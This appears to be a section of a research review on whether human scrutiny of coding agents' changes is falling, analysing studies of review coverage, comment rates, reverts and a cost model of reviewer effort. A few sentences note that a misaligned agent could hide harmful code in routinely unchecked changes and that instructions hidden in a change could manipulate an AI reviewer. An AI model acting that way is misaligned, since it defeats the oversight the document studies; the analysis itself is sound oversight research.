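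## Are projects and companies examining each change less?

A project can examine each change less even if none of its reviewers becomes more lenient, because the number of changes can grow faster than the number of reviewers. Several studies have followed whole projects or companies since coding agents came into use. They mostly measure scrutiny, meaning whether anyone reviewed a change, how much reviewers wrote, and how long the process took. Only reverts and later bug fixes give some indication of the errors that reviewers missed, and none of the studies measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

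### How many changes get a human review

Bodkin and colleagues have the broadest data. They examined public code from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects, which merged about 54,000 pull requests in the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 in the second quarter of 2026. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. A merged pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

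For pull requests with no detected AI use, that share stayed close to 80% and was 79% in June 2026. For those with signs of AI use, it was 71% in both October 2025 and June 2026, and ranged from 62% to 79% in between. The gap disappears, with both groups at 78% in June, if the average gives more weight to projects with more regular contributors instead of those that merge the most pull requests. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from projects where a small team merges a lot of changes, and it may have little to do with AI.

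Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only where it left a trace, such as a line crediting the tool or a pull request opened from an agent's account. They found traces in 17% of pull requests in the last quarter, but the true share is probably much higher, because some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging erase the traces that others leave. The group without detected AI therefore also contains a lot of AI-written code. Its steady coverage is reassuring, but the group isn't a clean sample of human work for comparison.

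*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of agent pull requests that went unreviewed fell between mid-2025 and early 2026, ending close to the share for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. Bodkin and colleagues found stable review coverage, but this doesn't contradict the fall, because their data skip mid-2025, when much of the change may have happened.

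Estimates of coverage vary widely, depending on the projects and on what counts as a review:

| Study | Changes counted | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agent pull requests in open-source projects | A person took part in about 16% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged pull requests by a person working with AI | 21% had a review or comment from someone else |
| He and colleagues | All pull requests at one company, at the end of the study | 68% |
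| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged pull requests with signs of AI use, June 2026 | 71% |
| *3100 Opinions* | Merged agent pull requests, early 2026 | About 86% |

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of how people and AI share work in open-source projects, counted only activity by someone other than the contributor. That choice matters for agents' work because, according to *3100 Opinions*, the developer who set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of human ones. Reading an agent's code before merging it is a form of review, but it doesn't involve a second person.

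Coverage can also change without any change in scrutiny. If a project starts requiring approval before merging, coverage rises to 100% even if reviewers spend two seconds on each approval.

The clearest fall in review coverage was at a company where He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold.

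People at the company reviewed more pull requests in total than before. The share that drew a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but volume grew to 3.1 times its old level, so the number with a comment rose by about two thirds. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests at the old volume. Some of that growth came from company policy, because late in the period the company began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some changes. Changes that never reached a person aren't evidence that reviewers became less vigilant, but the company as a whole still detects a smaller share of problems if the AI reviewer misses what a person would have caught.

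### Accounts that submit changes in bulk

Bodkin and colleagues report separately on 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in the first quarter of 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

These bulk accounts explain nearly all of the overall decline in human review. Across all groups, people reviewed about 76% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the bulk accounts, the share was about 77% in both periods.

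Part of the drop among bulk accounts occurred because the mix of projects in the data changed. The number of repositories with at least five pull requests rose from 465 to 1,152. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' changes in June 2026, although that share had fallen below 30% in February.

Bodkin and colleagues defined the accounts by volume alone. They did not classify what the accounts submitted or draw any conclusion about whether they used AI. The threshold of 300 pull requests a quarter is about five per working day. The average developer at He and colleagues' company was opening 133 a quarter by the end, so an engineer running several agents could pass it. A script that updates version numbers could too. Skipping human review would be much riskier for the engineer's changes than for the script's.

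The comment rate for these accounts is even harder to interpret. In June 2026, their changes received 0.80 comments per thousand lines, compared with 1.82 for ordinary changes without detected AI. But only 3–7% of the bulk accounts' pull requests received any comment on a specific line during the study period, so a few heavily discussed changes determine the average.

### Why comments per line have fallen

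Review coverage stayed steady outside the bulk accounts, but reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers have become less attentive. They propose that auditors test whether developers understand their own projects' code.

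Comments per line will fall if reviewers write less, but also if changes get longer. The published totals make it possible to separate the two:

| Merged pull requests with human review | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI | June 2026, signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

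Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, and by almost the same amount for changes with and without detected AI. The rest of the decline in comments per line came from longer changes. If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments on each pull request, comments per line would still have fallen to 61% of their early level for changes without detected AI and to 47% for those with it.

The growth in individual output would have a similar effect. Bodkin and colleagues tracked 337 regular contributors, whose median output rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. If the total number of lines had also grown 2.83 times while the number of comments stayed constant, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of their earlier level, close to the 36% for AI changes. This calculation is only an illustration, because the comment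 rates also cover code written by other people.

A change twice as long may not need twice as many comments. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers often have good reason to skip. AI tools may also write more lines to do the same job. He et al. found that lines per pull request rose at their company while the number of files stayed the same, and they suggest that wordier code may be part of the reason. But a reviewer who spends the same effort on a longer change will examine each part less.

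Comments would also become rarer if the code contained fewer faults, or if an AI reviewer had already pointed them out. At He and colleagues' company, AI tools reviewed most pull requests by the end of the study, and bots wrote about half of all comments. Bodkin and colleagues counted only comments on specific lines, so they would have recorded no comments from a reviewer who put every objection in one summary.

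### Is workload or trust responsible?

The increase in workload alone could make careful review impractical. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research that advises reading no more than 200 lines an hour, and reports that reviewers find fewer defects in large changes and under time pressure. At that rate, reviewing one regular contributor's output in Bodkin and colleagues' data would have taken about 31 hours a quarter in early 2024. By mid-2026 it would have taken about 89 hours, or more than two working weeks, which few teams can spend on each colleague's code.

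At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests as before, and the median pull request was 1.7 times as long. Reading them all at the old pace would have taken very roughly 3.5 times as many hours.

Overloaded reviewers would review all code less, including code written by people, while reviewers who have come to trust agents would mainly review agents' code less and would merge more of it.

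AI-labelled pull requests at this company got slightly more human comments than others. After adjusting for size, they were also about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. Both findings favour workload as the explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human code. However, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried the AI label by the end of the study. Reviewers who had come to trust AI-written code might have relaxed about every change, because nearly all of them were AI-written, and comparing labelled with unlabelled changes would not show this.

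Merge rates don't suggest growing leniency either. The company merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later. He et al. call the rate essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. In Bodkin et al.'s data, the share of pull requests merged within eight weeks fell from about 75% for those submitted in early 2024 to 57% for those submitted in the second quarter of 2026.

A project's merge rate can fall without its reviewers becoming stricter. Agents make it easy to open a pull request and abandon it, and the number of people submitting code to the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied roughly quadrupled, so more of the submissions probably came from strangers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Afroz and colleagues on open-source projects, which found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. A project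 might reject more work from strangers while its members approve changes from each other's agents after barely reading them.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* looked for changes as projects gained experience with agents. It covered 309 Python repositories with at least two agent pull requests each, and divided the time between each repository's first and last into four equal stages, which could be days long in one project and months long in another. The estimated chance that an agent's pull request would merge was 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7% in the four stages, and no two consecutive stages differed by a statistically significant amount. The number of comments hardly changed either. These results show no sign of rising approval or falling effort at the project level, although steady averages can hide changes in individual reviewers.

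Greater reliability can also increase reviewers' workload. People give more work to an agent that seldom fails, so better agents can produce more changes and leave reviewers less time for each one. The detection rate could then fall even if reviewers trusted the agent no more than before. In that case, hiring more reviewers or limiting the number of changes would help, but warning reviewers against complacency would not.

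### Time to merge and time spent reading

In the GitHub data behind *3100 Opinions*, agents' pull requests merge several times faster than human ones. But at He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled pull requests took about 22% longer than comparable ones from the first saved change to the end of the process. The difference may come from who merges them. In open-source projects, the developer who asked the agent for the change often merges it alone. If they read the code on their own machine before opening the pull request, the measured time doesn't include that review.

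Time to merge, like the delay before a review, includes time spent in queues. It also includes test runs and waiting for the author's replies. He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests waited about 15% longer for their first human review and took about 20% longer after it, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The extra time could mean that reviewers thought harder about AI-written code, or that the pull requests sat in the queue between replies.

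A company can also speed up merging by sending fewer changes through careful review. He et al. measured how long it took for 90% of merged changes to be merged. This time rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For changes with a written comment from a person, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, above the 63 hours before the rise. The share of merged changes that received such a review fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. The overall time fell because more changes skipped this slower review.

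Meta has published similar figures. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews changes judged to be low-risk so they don't have to wait for a person. As the number and size of changes grew at Meta, people reviewed a smaller share of them within 24 hours. Among more than 535,000 changes that RADAR handled, the median "review wall time" was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Wall time is elapsed time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. RADAR also took the easier changes, which people would probably have handled faster than average too. If RADAR picks out low-risk changes well, reviewers have more time for the rest, and a larger share of what they read will contain errors.

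None of these studies recorded active reading time. It would measure effort better than time to merge does, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. Reviewers read faster when they know that part of the code, when the description is clear, or when they have an AI summary to guide them, and more slowly when the code is confusing. Changes can also get larger. At He and colleagues' company, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. If reviewers spent an average of ten minutes per change both before and after, they would spend a little over half as much time on each line.

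### Reverts and later bug fixes

Reverts come closer to measuring errors that got past review, and at He and colleagues' company, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests. The statistical model implies that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests per developer by 1.8.

The revert rate can stay flat even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose that 10% of changes once contained an error and reviewers caught 70% of them, so 3% of changes had an error that escaped review. If the agent improves until only 5% of changes contain an error, but reviewers catch only 40% of them, errors still escape in 3% of changes. The revert rate would not move, even though reviewers now miss 60% of errors instead of 30%.

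Developers may also revert less often because an agent can write a fix in minutes, so errors that once led to a revert would lead to another bug fix instead. Bug fixes per developer at the company did rise faster than other work, by 2.6 times compared with 2.1 times for new features. He and colleagues had no record of which change each fix corrected, so the extra fixes may have dealt with new errors or with a backlog of old ones.

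To see whether AI-labelled changes led to more repairs, one paper tracked what developers did within seven days of merging a change. After an AI-labelled change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another change. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which an error in the earlier change would not explain. The two increases differ by about half a point, and in the paper's direct test the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. People who use AI heavily seem to be busier in general, rather than busier with repairs in particular. The test misses bugs that surface later or that someone else fixes.

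*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones, tracing bug fixes back to the changes that seemed to have introduced the bugs. The share of agent pull requests linked to a later bug fell by a small but statistically significant amount between the second and third stages of a project's experience with agents. This share was lower than the human share in every stage, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last stage.

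That is one of the few results about escaped errors over time, and it suggests that fewer escape per merged change. Better agents, better review or easier tasks could all explain the decline. It could also arise because people had less time to discover bugs in later changes before the data ended in November 2025. The tracing method is also crude. In an earlier test that the paper cites, only 39% of the changes that the tool flagged had caused a bug, and the tool found 67% of the changes that had caused one.

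### What developers say about their own reviewing

Surveys can cover effort that leaves no record, such as running the code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each, once for human-written pull requests and once for AI-written ones. For AI-written changes, running the code or trying it out ranked about one place higher, writing feedback ranked 0.8 places lower, and working through the difficult logic ranked the same. If these answers are accurate, reviewers write fewer comments on AI-written code partly because they test it more, so comments per line would exaggerate any loss of scrutiny.

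However, rankings don't measure hours. Someone who used to spend an hour on a change and now spends ten minutes could rank their activities the same way both times. Ranks are also relative, so a reviewer who does less of everything can still appear to do more of something.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a University of Saskatchewan survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, respondents said they were more willing to put effort into reviewing an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. This suggests that reviewers give their attention selectively, which could keep the detection rate from falling if the changes they set aside are harmless or never merged.

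Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can show a decline. If 40% of developers say today that they sometimes merge code without checking it, the figure may have been 20% or 60% two years ago. Asking people whether they check less than before doesn't solve this, because they have to remember how carefully they used to work, and the agents, their tasks and perhaps their jobs have changed since. The results of a second survey with new respondents might differ only because different people answered. Vella and Blincoe avoided this by surveying the same engineers twice, but their results don't show how closely people checked each change.

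Some individual accounts do describe a decline. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he and his colleagues increasingly depend on models to understand their own work, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". We can't tell from his account how many of his colleagues do the same, or how many errors he would have caught by looking.

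## Could reviewers catch fewer errors without becoming careless?

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of an agent's errors even if they check as carefully as ever. If the agent stops making its most obvious mistakes, the remaining errors are harder to spot. And if errors become rare, reviewers can reasonably spend less time on each change, because most of that time goes into reading correct code. Whether either explanation holds depends on which errors agents have stopped making.

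### Have agents' errors become rarer?

*The End of Code Review* describes a rise from under 2% to more than 80% in the share of problems AI systems solve on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. SWE-bench counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's existing tests, so the score leaves out any fault those tests don't cover. Many failed attempts never reach a reviewer, because the agent or its user sees the failing tests first, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the changes people review contain an error.

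Measurements from real projects are cruder. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests that people and five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Part of the study searched the added lines for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also about eight times as long as the other agents'.

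The comparison favours agents over people, but it covers a single period of about seven months, so it doesn't show whether agents were improving. A search for fixed patterns also finds only easily recognised faults, such as a password in the code, and would overlook a missing check on who may read a file. The evidence from reverts is mixed, since they were about half as common after Codex's changes as after people's, but somewhat more common after Devin's.

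*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) instead looked at who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as its share of all changes would predict, and Aider, another agent, a little over half as often. But the last change before a fix didn't necessarily cause the bug, and the method leaves out bugs that an agent fixed. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of the work after people started using Claude Code. Those projects may have had more bugs, or they may have used the agent to clear old ones.

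Evidence about change over time is even scarcer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found a small decline in later bugs, which could reflect better reviewing rather than better agents. It also found that as projects gained experience with agents, they merged a growing share of the changes that implemented functions or user interfaces and a shrinking share of those that dealt with tests or simulations. But these are trends in approval rather than in errors caught, and projects may have given their agents harder work.

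Anthropic's figures on seriously harmful sessions compare ways of approving actions rather than older and newer agents, so they can't show whether agents now take unauthorised actions less often.

Tests that give the same tasks to successive models show a clearer trend, though the tasks are artificial. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) analysed 380,800 short programs by 32 models from seven developers. Each of the 119 tasks involved an operation with a security risk, but the instructions didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether a program worked, and another attacked it. In every model family, the newest release wrote more programs that passed both sets than the first release did. For OpenAI's main models, the published figures imply that the share of programs that worked but failed the security test fell from about 30% for GPT-4o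 to 10% for GPT-5, and was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Everyday error rates will be lower, because most changes don't involve such risky operations. The tests are more useful as evidence that models improve on some kinds of error but not others. OpenAI's main models stopped putting untrusted input into web pages in ways that let attackers run code there. But nearly every model, old or new, copied outside text into log files without removing the line breaks, which lets attackers forge log entries.

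Some errors returned in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code in which a number could grow too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any other new model. In a text-search task, older models wrote a plain search, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's input as a flexible search pattern, which an attacker can exploit to tie up the computer. Reviewers who had learned from experience to trust an agent on these tasks would have been wrong to keep trusting it after the upgrade.

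An agent's record in one programming language can mislead reviewers about its code in another. Among working programs that had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the verification method, so the models could hardly get it wrong. Someone who had mostly reviewed an agent's Python code would greatly overestimate the security of its Go code.

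### When the remaining errors are harder to find

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, which is 72 + 6 = 78 errors, so their detection rate d is 78%. A better agent does the same amount of work with 20 errors, 5 obvious and 15 subtle. The reviewers are as good as before at finding each kind, and on average they catch 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 errors. Their detection rate has dropped to 45%, although the number of errors they miss has halved from 22 to 11.

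The whole drop comes from a change in the mix of errors. If both kinds had become five times rarer, d would have stayed at 78%. A study that measured only the overall detection rate couldn't distinguish this decline from one caused by reviewers becoming careless.

Something similar happened in the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Their figures for Google's main models imply the following results for every 100 programs:

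| Result | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not work | 31 | 6 |
| Worked but was insecure | 31 | 28 |
| Worked and was secure | 38 | 66 |

Programs that didn't work became five times rarer, while those that worked but were insecure hardly declined. The share of faulty programs whose only fault was a security one rose from half to more than four fifths. Good functional tests would automatically catch the programs that don't work, so a team's reviewers would mostly face security faults, which had declined least. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites evidence of such filtering in real projects. Ehsani and colleagues found that agents' unmerged pull requests failed automated checks more often than merged ones.

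The mix of minor and serious errors can also change. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in Python code written by AI, criticises earlier work for relying on total counts, which can hide such a change. As its title indicates, changing the structure of the prompt redistributed the weaknesses without reducing them. If serious errors become a larger share of the total, a reviewer who catches the same proportion of errors as before could miss more of the serious ones.

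Many practitioners believe that agents' errors are hard to find because the code around them looks good. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey of US technology leaders by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use. The leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's, praising its clean structure and consistent style, but they also said it caused nearly twice as many critical problems once it was running. The faults tended to appear in unusual cases, or when several parts of a program ran at once.

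The survey can't establish that polish hides faults. It compared AI code with human code that colleagues had reviewed, but most teams said they often released AI code without checking it line by line. The extra problems in the AI code could therefore come from the missing review. New Relic also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies should monitor their software more closely.

Kraishan found some evidence that agents' code looks tidier. Codex left fewer overlong lines and notes about unfinished work than people did. A typical change by Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code included explanatory comments, while a typical human change had none. Notes about unfinished work warn reviewers, so faults may be easier to miss without them, but well-explained code may be easier to check.

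The experimental evidence concerns people who write code with AI, not people who review it. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study in which developers who used an assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. According to Kraishan, another such study reached a partly conflicting conclusion. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to put the same fault into a tidy and an untidy version of the same change and compare how often reviewers caught it.

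### How much checking is worth the time?

A reviewer may have good reason to spend less time on a more reliable agent's work, even if the mix of errors stays the same. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why. It shows what sensible effort could look like, not how reviewers behave.

Suppose that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a faulty change has a probability of 1 − e^(−kt) of finding the error. The constant k describes how quickly the reviewer finds errors. The first few minutes are the most productive, and each further minute adds less. An escaped error costs L, and a minute of review costs c. The expected cost of a change is then

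cost = c × t + p × L × e^(−kt)

The first term is the reviewer's time, and the second is the expected damage from an error that escapes. The cost is lowest when another minute of review would prevent exactly as much damage as the minute costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives k × p × L × e^(−kt) = c, and so

best time = (1/k) × ln(kpL/c)

If this value is negative, the best review time is zero. Let k = 0.1, so that ten minutes of review would find 63% of errors, and let L = 1,000 and c = 1, so that an escaped error is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of work.

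| Error rate (p) | Best review time | Detection rate (d) | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes | Total cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 minutes | 95% | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 16 minutes | 80% | 10 | 26 |
| 2% | 7 minutes | 50% | 10 | 17 |
| 1% | 0 minutes | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 5 | 5 |

As the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the detection rate falls from 95% to 50%, but errors still escape in 1% of changes. The reviewer stops when the chance that the change contains an undetected error falls to c ÷ (kL), which is 1% here. With a better agent, that chance starts closer to 1%, so the reviewer stops sooner, and the only benefit is the time saved.

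The reviewer could instead keep spending 30 minutes on every change. At an error rate of 2%, one error per 1,000 changes would then escape instead of ten. But the extra review would take about 23,000 minutes and prevent nine errors, saving only 9,000 minutes. Below an error rate of 1%, even the first minute of review saves less than a minute, so a sensible reviewer would stop checking and every error the agent makes would escape.

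We would therefore expect a falling detection rate, shorter reviews and more approvals from a sensible reviewer as well as from a complacent one.

### Where the simple model breaks down

In practice, the reviewer doesn't know p. A natural way to estimate it is to count how often one finds an error, but that count leaves out the errors one missed. Suppose that the true error rate is 3%, for which the best review time is 11 minutes. The reviewer starts at that level, then repeatedly takes the share of changes in which they found an error as the new estimate of p:

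| Assumed error rate | Review time | Actual detection rate | Changes in which the reviewer finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11 minutes | 67% | 2% |
| 2% | 7 minutes | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1.5% | 4 minutes | 33% | 1% |
| 1% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0% |

After three revisions, the reviewer has stopped checking, and three times as many errors escape as before. This is complacency because the agent's real failures warrant 11 minutes of checking, even though the reviewer adjusted to the evidence at every step. If the true error rate were 5%, the same habit would do less harm, and the reviewer would settle at about 13 minutes instead of 16. Hearing about the missed errors would correct the reviewer's estimate of the error rate.

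Using a single value of L also obscures rare disasters. Suppose that, besides ordinary errors, one change in 1,000 contains an error that would cause a loss of 100,000 minutes. The risk of that error alone would justify 23 minutes of review, even if the ordinary errors justify only seven. Reviewers wouldn't learn this from recent experience, because they might approve hundreds of changes before encountering such an error.

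If the remaining errors are subtler, k falls and each minute of review finds less. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 5% to 2% while k drops from 0.1 to 0.05. The best review time falls from 16 minutes to zero, so even a perfectly sensible reviewer would let errors through in 2% of changes instead of 1%. The total cost per change would still fall, from 26 to 20, but only because the reviewer saves time.

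Reviewers may also give errors less weight than the people harmed by them do. A developer who approves a faulty change might lose an hour, while customers lose their data. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss from an error, they gain nothing from reviewing at an error rate of 5%. If they stopped reviewing, errors would escape in 5% of changes instead of 1%, and the total loss to everyone would nearly double. Holding people accountable for their decisions may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked automation more.

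The calculation also assumes that errors are accidents. Someone who wants to add harmful code to a project can put it in the kind of change that people check least and make it look routine. An agent pursuing an aim that its users don't share could do the same. A long record of harmless changes is then weak evidence that the next one is harmless, and cutting review where the record is best makes harmful code easier to hide there. Bodkin and colleagues list attempts to get around security controls among the things that inattentive researchers could miss.

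Finally, people learn how a program works by reviewing changes to it, but the model counts catching errors as the only benefit of review. If each minute of review also saved half a minute of work later, c would fall to 0.5, and the best review time at an error rate of 2% would double to 14 minutes. Too little review may also make people worse at finding errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs. The participants were learning to program with the library, not reviewing code, so it's uncertain how much reviewers would lose by reading less.

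### Is lighter review justified?

Yu and colleagues argue that the people in their study reduced their effort more than better code would justify, and they attribute this mainly to habituation. They add that the cause makes no practical difference, because agents' work gets more approvals and less scrutiny either way.

The model gives a rough idea of how much less effort would be sensible. In that study, the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. If each review covered one change, and reviewers followed the model exactly and requested changes only when they found an error, errors would escape in 1% of changes both before and after the fall. The error rate would therefore have fallen from 12.2% to 6.6%, and the best review time would fall from 25 minutes to 19, about a quarter. It would fall by 36% if missed errors did a fifth as much harm, and by about 14% if they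 did ten times as much. In the study, reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments and 28% fewer words per review.

The size of the decline is consistent with reviewers adjusting sensibly, although comment counts don't directly measure review time and nobody knows whether the agents' error rate really fell as much as the calculation assumes. The cause still matters, because errors would have kept escaping at the same rate if the agents had improved that much, while the same cut in review time would have let nearly twice as many through if they hadn't improved.

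A longer version of *The End of Code Review* cites a study in which developers accepted more and more of an AI tool's suggestions, and describes this as "growing calibrated trust". Rising acceptance shows that trust grew, but we would need to know how often the suggestions were right to call that trust calibrated.

Martin Monperrus, the computer scientist who wrote that paper, goes further and argues that companies should stop requiring human review of routine changes. He notes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that a study at Microsoft concluded that reviews mostly don't find deep bugs. AI reviewers can read the whole project, run the tests and check every change without getting tired. As AI reviewers improve, people have fewer errors left to find, but their time costs as much as before. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes,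 new designs and code that a named person must by law answer for.

The effort model supports the logic of this argument. If agents make errors in 5% of changes and an AI reviewer catches four fifths of those errors, the error rate in the changes that reach a person falls to 1%. In the example, human review is no longer worth the effort at that rate. If people catch few deep bugs anyway, a company loses little by dropping their review. But *The End of Code Review* presents no new measurements, so it doesn't show that real projects have reached this point. It relies partly on benchmark scores, which leave out many of the faults that matter in review.

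Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may overlook the same faults that an AI author tends to produce. He suggests using several reviewers based on different models, as well as specialised ones for security. But models from seven developers nearly all made the log-file error. A model may catch an error in review that it would make when writing, but we can't assume that reviewers from different companies will miss different errors. Monperrus also concedes that instructions hidden in a change could manipulate an AI reviewer, and that no complete defence exists.

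Bodkin and colleagues object to replacing people for another reason. They are concerned with companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI, where a flaw in the code could carry over into the next model and be hard to detect. They think that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, and that AI review is no substitute for human review until someone has shown it is adequate. They also expect the volume of code to overwhelm people long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand.

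In the proposed audits of understanding, independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behavior without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. This would protect understanding without requiring anyone to read every line. But no company has tried it. The audits also address lost understanding more directly than they address a low detection rate, because someone who can explain a program's design may still miss a faulty line in it.

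The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Monperrus mainly discusses routine software and keeps people in charge of high-stakes decisions. Bodkin and colleagues discuss some of the highest-stakes software there is, and they would check only a sample of it. They disagree more sharply about what to do while nobody knows how good AI review is. Monperrus thinks human review of routine work is already too expensive to justify, while Bodkin and colleagues would keep people responsible until there is strong evidence that they can safely step back.

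*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* takes a position between them, based on practitioners' articles and online discussions. It proposes that AI can make software better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review. On that view, lighter review is most defensible for changes that a team can easily undo, if the team also traces later failures to the changes that caused them. A team that doesn't trace its failures could keep reducing its checking, like the reviewer who stopped at an error rate of 3%, because each reduction would seem to confirm that the agent was safe.

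## What measurements would settle the question?

To learn whether a more reliable agent makes reviewers catch fewer errors, researchers would have to vary the agent's error rate and keep the rest of the work the same. None of the studies of coding agents described so far did that. A randomised experiment with planted errors would come closest to settling the question, but companies could get part of the answer from cheaper measurements.

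### A randomised experiment

Researchers could take a large pool of agent-written changes that experts have checked and corrected, and put real agent errors back into some of them. They would randomly assign reviewers to one of two agents that differ only in error rate, with errors in 20% of one agent's changes and 2% of the other's. Both groups would review the same number of changes, of the same length and on the same kinds of task.

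Reviewers learn from these errors how reliable their agent is. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers would also seed the review stream with a small number of known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them. Both groups would get the same seeded errors at the same randomly chosen points. Half could come from an older agent and half from a newer one, to show whether newer agents' mistakes are harder to spot.

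Every month, the researchers would calculate each group's detection rate, d, on the seeded errors. They would also count false alarms. To measure active reading time, they would log only the minutes in which a reviewer has a change open and is scrolling, typing or running the code. The main explanations for a falling detection rate predict different results:

| Explanation | Seeded errors caught | False alarms | Active reading time |
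|---|---|---|---|
| Harder errors | Both groups catch fewer of the newer agent's errors | Same in both groups | Same in both groups |
| Fatigue | Both groups catch fewer late in a session and recover after a break | May change late in a session | May shrink late in a session |
| Stricter criterion for objecting | Fewer with the reliable agent | Fewer with the reliable agent | Little difference |
| Less reading | Fewer with the reliable agent | Little difference | Shorter with the reliable agent |

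Reviewers who read less when an agent is more reliable could be complacent or sensibly calibrated. In the effort model from the previous section, the best review time at a 2% error rate was seven minutes, which is long enough to catch half the errors. Reviewers who spent that long would be well calibrated, even if those reviewing an agent with a 20% error rate caught 95% of its errors. If they spent only two minutes, they would catch 18% and would be complacent.

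To make this comparison for real reviewers, researchers would need to know how quickly reviewers find errors and how much damage an escaped error does. They could estimate the speed by randomly assigning some changes a reading time, such as five or 15 minutes. The damage is harder to estimate and matters more. In the model, two-minute reviews raise the total loss per change only from about 17 minutes to 18. If each escaped error did ten times as much damage, the best review time would be 30 minutes, and two-minute reviews would raise the loss from 40 minutes to about 166.

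The researchers could also raise the reliable agent's error rate from 2% to 10% partway through, without telling the reviewers. Well-calibrated reviewers should read more closely once they notice more errors, while complacent reviewers might find too few of the extra errors to adjust.

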